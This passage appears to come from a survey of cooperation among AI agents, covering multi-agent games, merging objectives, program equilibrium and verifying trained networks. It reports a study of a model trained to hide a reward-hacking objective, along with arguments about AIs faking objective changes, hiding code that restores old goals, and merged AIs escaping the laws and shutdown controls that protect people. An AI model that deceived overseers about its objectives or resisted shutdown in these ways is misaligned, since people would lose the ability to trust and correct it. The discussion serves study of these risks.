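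The simplest of the three games was Escape Room, where each agent can pull a lever, stand at a door or stay put. An agent that pulls loses 1 point. If at least half of the agents pull at once, the door opens and every agent standing there gets 10 points. The highest possible total for five agents is 17, with three pulling and two leaving. Selfish agents never learned to pull. The best self-referenced agents reached 17, as did agents that saw the others' true payoffs.

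In both cases, however, the same three agents gave up some of their payoff to pull the lever in every episode. When the agents kept a record of who had been ahead in past episodes, different agents took on this role, but the total payoff fell by about a quarter. Each of the five agents pulled at the first step with probability of about 0.35, and exactly three did so only 18% of the time. Giving them accurate records of everyone's payoffs barely helped, because they had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

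In Clean Up with five agents, the agents that saw true payoffs and put a plain weight on the others' average payoff collected the most apples, 1,530, but two of them did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Self-referenced agents with guilt and envy collected about 12% fewer apples but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. They did better than agents that had guilt and envy but saw true payoffs. Mohamed and colleagues think seeing true payoffs was a hindrance because an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, and a strong guilt penalty then discourages eating. But in the main comparison only the self-referenced agents had the look-ahead, which could account for the difference.

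Results were weaker in Commons Harvest, where the best self-referenced agents collected twice as many apples as selfish ones but fewer than agents that saw true payoffs. The beam's penalty of 50 dominated what the self-referenced agents learned about payoffs, which probably made their estimates for apples less accurate.

A further test in Clean Up shows that knowing payoffs accurately isn't enough. When each agent could see only a 15-by-15 window, the self-referenced agents with guilt, envy and the look-ahead earned nothing, even though their payoff estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true values. The look-ahead failed because it had to estimate another agent's prospects from an unfamiliar part of the map. Adding it to agents that saw true payoffs also reduced their harvest to nothing. Agents that used the estimates only to reinforce actions did about as well as before.

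All of these tests gave every agent the same payoff for the same event. Mohamed and colleagues then made apples worth 2 instead of 1 to two of the five agents in Clean Up. A self-referenced agent couldn't detect this difference, so it kept valuing every apple at what an apple was worth to itself. The table shows what the poorest agent earned.

| Formula | True payoffs | Self-referenced |
|---|---|---|
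| Plain weight on others' average | 1 | 101 |
| Social value orientation | 16 | 121 |
| Guilt and envy | 117 | 224 |

The self-referenced agents still shared more evenly. But none of the groups, including those that saw true payoffs, gave the high-value agents noticeably more or fewer apples, so those agents ended up with about twice the payoff. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show whether judging others by one's own values would mislead an agent that would otherwise have acted on the difference in values.

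Apple-Pear shows how an agent can go wrong by using its own values to estimate its partner's payoff. Suppose an agent that prefers apples can leave a pear for its partner. The agent gives up 0.5 and the partner gains 1, so the agent should leave the pear if the weight it places on the partner's payoff is above 0.5. A self-referenced agent, which uses its own values, estimates the partner's gain at only 0.5, so it leaves the pear only if its weight is above 1. With an apple, the agent gives up 1 and the partner gains 0.5, so leaving it is worthwhile only at a weight above 2, but a self-referenced agent would do so at any weight above 1. The method fails completely if the partner's payoff comes from events that have no value to the agent.

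The estimate also doesn't reveal the partner's own weights. Two partners in the same position get the same estimate, even if one would help the agent and the other would exploit it.

### What hidden objectives do to a population

Whether agents can see each other's objectives also affects which objectives survive. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, studied this in a model with the following conditions:

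- Chance decides who meets whom, and each pair plays a two-person game.
- Individuals act on their own preferences, but the game's payoffs determine which preferences spread.
- Matched individuals see each other's preferences always, never or with some probability in between.

If agents always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, so mutual defection can't last in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a few newcomers with Stag Hunt preferences enter a selfish population. They prefer to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. They recognise selfish agents and defect against them, so each side gets a payoff of 1, but they can cooperate with each other and get 3 each. They do at least as well as selfish agents in every match, so they spread.

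Newcomers with a fixed weight above one third would not, because they cooperate with everyone. In a mostly selfish population they would earn close to 0, while the selfish agents would earn at least 1, so an agent's regard for others has to depend on whom it is facing.

Dekel and colleagues prove that when individuals never see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game's own payoffs. They also prove that every strict equilibrium, in which an agent would lose by changing its strategy alone, is stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only stable outcome is therefore mutual defection. A selfish agent that enters a population of cooperators gets 4 in each match instead of 3, and the others can't identify it in advance. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both strict equilibria, so the worse outcome is stable as well as the better one.

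Selfish play can return even when agents' preferences aren't selfish. Agents that put a weight of 0.2 on the other agent's payoff defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, as selfish agents do, so selection can't remove them. But they would behave differently from selfish agents in a game where helping meant giving up less of their own payoff.

Agents can sustain cooperation even if they observe each other's preferences only some of the time. Suppose that in each match of the Prisoner's Dilemma both agents see each other's preferences with probability q, and otherwise neither does. Everyone in the population cooperates unless they see that their partner is selfish, so they each get 3 when matched with one another. A selfish newcomer gets 1 when its partner recognises it and 4 otherwise, which averages 4 − 3q. The newcomer therefore earns less than the others if q is above one third.

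Whether cooperators spread also depends on how agents are matched. If preferences are hidden but agents meet their own kind with probability a, a few unconditional cooperators in a selfish population earn 3a on average, compared with about 1 for selfish agents, so they would spread if a were above one third. They can't spread this way under random matching, because newcomers are rare and almost never meet one another.

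In the calculation, q is the chance of seeing an agent's real preferences. If selfish agents can imitate whatever sign of regard the others look for, q is only the chance of detecting the imitation. Past behaviour is a poor sign of an agent's real preferences for the reasons given above, but software agents could let others read their code.

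## Merging objectives into one, and proving it

Agents that can read each other's code could all adopt one weighted sum of their objectives, or jointly build a successor that maximises this sum and give it their resources. They would then have no conflict of interest. But they would first have to agree on the weights, and each would need evidence that the others had adopted the sum.

### Where the weights come from

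The usual argument for a weighted sum is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off. According to *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), the theorem applies when the parties hold the same beliefs about what each policy will lead to. A Pareto-optimal policy is then one that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their payoffs.

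Suppose two companies, A and B, share an agent that can choose among four plans.

| A's payoff | B's payoff | Weight on A at which the agent picks this plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Above 0.83 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.6 to 0.83 |
| 8 | 6 | Never |
| 7 | 8 | Below 0.6 |

The plan that yields 8 and 6 is not best at any weight, because a coin flip between the plans above and below it in the table would yield 8 and 6.5 on average. Every other plan is best at some weight, including the one that leaves B with nothing. So the theorem implies that the companies should use a weighted sum, but it doesn't determine which one.

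That depends on what each could get without a deal. If A could get 8 alone and B could get 4, the only plan that benefits both gives A 9 and B 5, so A's weight has to be at least 0.6. If A could get only 6 alone, equal weights would be enough, and A would get 7. A therefore has a reason to claim that it could get 8 alone even if it could get only 6. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) lists this kind of exaggeration among the problems that a method for negotiating over a shared agent still has to solve.

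A could also exaggerate how much it cares. If it reports all its payoffs at twice their true size, an agent that weights the parties equally switches from the plan that gives A a payoff of 7 to the one that gives it 9. So the weights mean little unless the parties also agree on how to measure payoffs.

### Merging instead of trading

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, compared cooperation between AIs to cooperation between companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with not knowing what the other side knows. Companies that merge avoid some of this, but then have to keep managers and staff acting in the owners' interest. AIs could avoid that problem by building a new AI to maximise a weighted average of their objectives and transferring everything they own to it. They would have to check the new AI only once, during construction,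 which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

If so, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. AIs that can modify themselves could get the same result by each adopting the common objective, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. Dai suggests this process might stop at two groups, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

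A later forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, suggests that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people could not rely on such laws to protect them too. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it might also be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put the safer AI at a disadvantage.

Dai soon found cases in which AIs would refuse such a merger. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a merged AI would have a 90% chance of success if it pursued the paperclip goal and an 88% chance if it pursued the staple goal. If it weighted the two goals equally, it would always make paperclips, so the staple AI would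 gain nothing by joining.

Changing the weights doesn't solve this. A slightly higher weight on staples makes the merged AI always choose staples, and at the weight in between it is indifferent between the two choices. A coin flip would give the two AIs a 45% and a 44% chance of success, which both might prefer to war, but no weighted sum ranks the flip above both certain choices. Critch notes the general problem that weights can leave several policies tied when the parties may accept only some of them. The two AIs would have to write the coin flip into their agreement.

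### When the parties hold different beliefs

Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a safe, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. The contents are worth 3, and trying a combination costs a dollar, which is worth 2 if spent elsewhere. Separately, each AI expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from its guess, so it goes ahead. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and expect 1.35, which is less than 2, so it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs would therefore rather stay separate.

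Critch worked out what a shared agent has to do instead. For two parties, at each step it should choose the action that maximises:

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w is a party's starting weight, P is the probability its beliefs gave to everything the agent has observed so far, and E is its expected payoff according to its own beliefs. The formula never averages the parties' beliefs, and it shifts weight towards the party whose beliefs predicted the observations better.

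Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and it then rains.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to rain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight after rain, rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A second rainy day with the same forecasts would move the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06. If Alice and Bob had agreed on the chance of rain, both products would have been the same and the weights would have stayed equal, as in Harsanyi's case.

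The arithmetic is the same as in Bayesian updating, but as the agent learns whose forecasts to trust, it also gives more weight to what the better forecaster wants. Critch's example of a robot that divides a cake shows why both parties would agree to this. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Critch has them disagree about the cake's colour, but a disagreement about rain works equally well.

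After rain, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.8 × 30 = 24 and splitting it scores 20, so Alice gets all of it. In dry weather, Bob gets all of it. Beforehand, each is 80% sure of getting the whole cake and so expects 24, which is better than a certain 20. No fixed weight lets both of them expect 24. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake and both get 20. Outside that range, one of them always gets everything, and at the two boundaries one of them can expect at most 20.

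Alice and Bob have in effect made a bet, and they can't both be right about the odds. Whatever the weather, the bet produces a total of 30, whereas splitting the cake would produce 40. An observer who gives rain a 50% chance would expect 15 for each of them. The policy is Pareto-optimal only when each side judges it by its own forecast, so parties that care about the total have reason to hesitate before adopting it.

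The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Bob might ask why Alice is so sure of rain. If she has seen a weather report, he would do better to change his forecast than to bet against her. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for the other's information, but leaves the method for later work.

### Whether the loser honours the deal

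Once it has rained, Bob gets nothing from the robot and no longer has a reason to take part. Suppose either can break the agreement, and that they would then quarrel and each get the equivalent of 10. Bob would break it after rain and Alice would break it in dry weather, so both would get 10 every time. If they foresee this, they will agree to split the cake instead. The bet is worth making only if the loser would face a penalty of at least 10 for breaking the agreement.

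Critch and Russell acknowledge that their more attractive contracts depend on the parties' willingness to uphold them after the bets are settled. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) examined when the losing party would notice it was losing. The agent moved around a grid that contained two kinds of goal. One party valued the first kind and believed every move would succeed, while the other valued the second kind and believed each move had a 20% chance of going astray.

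In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent started towards the second party's goal. Each successful move multiplied the odds in the first party's favour by 1/0.8. After eight in a row, the odds had shifted by a factor of about six, and the agent turned round. The second party's estimate of its future reward stayed high until then and dropped sharply afterwards. In a world where moves could go astray, the first move did. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and could never recover.

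Desai and colleagues point out that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment gave the parties no way to do so, but it shows when the temptation would arise. A party that is certain of something false can lose its whole stake after a single observation.

Dai's version of merging offers some protection, because parties that have transferred all their assets to the successor have little left to break the deal with. It suits AIs willing to give up their separate existence. Countries or companies that share an AI still exist alongside it, as Critch and Russell note, and they may be able to switch it off, sabotage it or build another.

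### Programs that read one another

Before handing anything over, each side would want to check what the other's agent, or the joint successor, will do. This is simplest when the program is short enough to read. In the game-theoretic model of this case, each player chooses a program instead of an action, and the programs can read each other's code. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to Howard in 1988 and its formal treatment to Tennenholtz in 2004.

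Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, gives Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which works as follows:

1. It receives the text of both programs.
2. It compares them character by character.
3. If they are identical, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player instead submits a program that always defects, the texts differ, so the original program also defects and the player who switched gets 1. Switching to a program that always cooperates gets that player 0. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so two selfish players cooperate in a single round, even with no history.

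However, an extra space in one copy of the program makes both copies defect, although they would otherwise behave identically. The players therefore have to agree on the exact text in advance. They may also agree on a program that always defects, since two such programs are an equilibrium as well.

Reading each other's code lets players trust an agreement, but it doesn't settle how they split the gains, and unfair agreements can be stable too. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* describes Tennenholtz's general result that programs can sustain any outcome in which both players get at least what they could secure for themselves, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, a matching pair of programs could make one player always cooperate while the other defects 60% of the time, giving them average payoffs of 1.2 and 3.6. The exploited player would still do worse by submitting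 any other program.

A program could avoid the need for identical text by simulating its opponent and copying the result. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Tennenholtz avoided endless programs by allowing only code without loops. Oesterheld's program instead cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise does what its opponent would do against it. When two of these programs meet, the simulations run about 20 deep on average before one cooperates outright, and each program above it then copies that cooperation. Always defecting against this program earns an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, which is less than the 3 earned by cooperating.

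Programs can also try to prove what an opponent will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that the results can be counterintuitive, even when each side sees the other's procedures completely. For example, if a program defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, two copies of it will cooperate given enough time to search, although one might expect both to defect. If a proof existed that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that a system able to prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement itself. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and both copies find it.

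By the same reasoning, two copies of a friendlier program, one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, will both find such a proof and defect. Someone who read the code and expected it to cooperate would predict the wrong outcome. Critch and colleagues list ten open problems and argue that game theory is still poorly equipped for such cases.

### Why a trained network is harder to check

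A modern AI system's behaviour comes from a neural network, and no line of code states its objective. The network may contain billions of numbers, which training has adjusted to produce actions that earned reward. Anyone with the file can see every number, but nobody knows how to work out from them alone what the network will pursue in a new situation.

Two agents could still check whether their networks are identical, as Tennenholtz's program does, and this could help copies cooperate. Oesterheld has discussed a related argument that an agent should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because its own cooperation makes the opponent's more likely. He argues that to gain the most from such cooperation, everyone involved should maximise the same weighted sum of their objectives. But identical networks don't prove that the agents already do this. If a network has learned to collect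 as many apples as possible for whichever agent it controls, two copies playing Gathering will have conflicting objectives.

Reading the training program instead would show which weight the designer put on others' payoffs, but the network may have learned a different objective. This also weakens Dai's argument that a new AI is easy to verify. If two companies train a joint successor, each can inspect the data and code to check that the other hasn't slipped in a different reward. But even if both are honest, the system could still pursue an objective that neither of them chose.

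Researchers have tested other ways for auditors to identify a trained model's objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that score models during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then examined the model without being told what was wrong. Three found the objective by studying the model's behaviour, its training data and its internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not find it.

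Those results are encouraging for a developer that audits its own model, since the successful teams had the kind of access a developer has. A rival company would have to grant that access to an outsider, and might train its model to pass the audit. The experiment also had a known answer, whereas auditors who find nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether it has no hidden objective or they have missed one. Verifying a merger would also take more precision than discovering that a model secretly flatters its scorers, because auditors would have to establish, for example, that the model weighs two companies' payoffs at 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.4.

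METR's 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used a different kind of evidence, the agents' own messages and reasoning. These included the agents' stated reasons for joining, which their actions alone would not have revealed. But training also shapes what reasons agents state. A stated reason can be incomplete or false, and agents with different objectives can give the same one.

### Changing an objective to win trust

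*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an advanced AI might change its own objective because others can partly observe it. An AI normally has reason to keep its objective, since an AI that wants paperclips will judge any new objective by how many paperclips it would lead to. It has reason to change only if it cares how others treat it, including whether they trust it, if they can at least partly see its objective, and if the change therefore leaves it better off by its old standard.

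A promise is the simplest case. Suppose an AI would gain 5 from Alice's help, and it promises her a reward that would reduce that gain by 2. Once she has helped, the AI has no reason to give her the reward, so Alice doesn't expect it and doesn't help. If the AI visibly changes its objective so that it does worse by breaking the promise than by keeping it, Alice helps, and the AI gives her the reward and gains 3 overall.

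It would do even better by faking the change and keeping all 5. If Alice detects a fake with probability q and then refuses to help, faking earns 5(1 − q) on average, which is more than 3 when q is below 0.4. Miller and colleagues expect AIs to look for signs of change that are hard to fake, and to choose objectives that others can verify easily. An AI might also change its objective sincerely but hide a program that later restores the old one. The changed AI would not want the old objective restored, so it would spend resources searching its own code for such a program, which makes the change less valuable.

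Sincerely changing an objective can also be dangerous. In one of their examples, an AI that values only paperclips allies with one that values only thumbtacks, and both adopt an objective that gives each item half weight. They then meet a powerful third AI that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. If war would leave 10 of each item and surrender would yield 30 thumbtacks and no paperclips, surrender scores 15 under the joint objective and war scores 10. Both therefore surrender, and the AI that originally valued only paperclips agrees to oppose them.

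The AI could have protected itself by committing in advance to refuse any later change that was bad for paperclips. But its ally needs to know that the commitment to thumbtacks will last, and will trust the AI less if it still uses the old objective to decide which changes to accept.

The incentive for an AI to change its objective can also work against cooperation. When two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, one that has visibly changed its objective so that it would refuse less than $80 will probably get $80, but if both do this, they get nothing. Before a merger, each side would similarly gain from adopting an objective that forces the other to concede it a higher weight. Miller and colleagues also expect that an AI far more powerful than everyone around it would not bother to change its objective. Their argument is theoretical and depends on an AI being able to rewrite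 its objective precisely, which nobody can yet do with a neural network.

### Contracts that ignore motives

Agents can also keep their own objectives and agree on what each will do. Willis and colleagues describe contracts that commit players to particular actions. They credit Christoffersen and colleagues (2022) with formalizing such contracts, which can include payments, for games that unfold over many steps. The payments depend on what an agent does, unlike in reward exchange, where agents share whatever they earn.

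In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 and its partner loses 3. Suppose both agents sign a contract that requires a defector to pay the other agent 3.

| | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 4, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Because the partner is fully compensated, defecting now lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and leaves its partner's unchanged. Cooperation is therefore dominant whatever weight w the agent puts on its partner's payoff, even a negative one, so the partner doesn't need to know the agent's motives. A payment of only 1.5 would deter a selfish agent, but a spiteful one with w = −0.5 would still defect, because it would give up 0.5 to lower its partner's payoff by 1.5.

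The contract requires someone to see who defected and collect the money. If the enforcer catches only a share q of defections, a selfish agent expects to pay 3q, so q has to be above one third to deter defection. Someone also has to define defection. That is easy in a game with two actions, but Willis and colleagues note that a contract for a longer game may have to cover every combination of actions in every state. In Gathering, for example, a fine for firing the beam wouldn't stop an agent from blocking its rival's path.

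Besides courts, Willis and colleagues mention smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that make an agreed payment when a condition is met. They also mention agents that submit programs to play for them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) groups such arrangements with institutions because they either change the payoffs from outside or make a conditional promise binding.

Alice and Bob could use one for their bet on the weather, by each depositing 10 with a third party they both trust before the robot divides the cake. The loser would gain nothing by breaking the agreement, because they would forfeit the deposit. The third party would only have to check whether someone had broken the agreement, which is far easier than auditing an objective. But it would have to be strong enough to stop the loser from taking the deposit back. If all AIs had merged into Dai's last two groups,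 no such party would exist.
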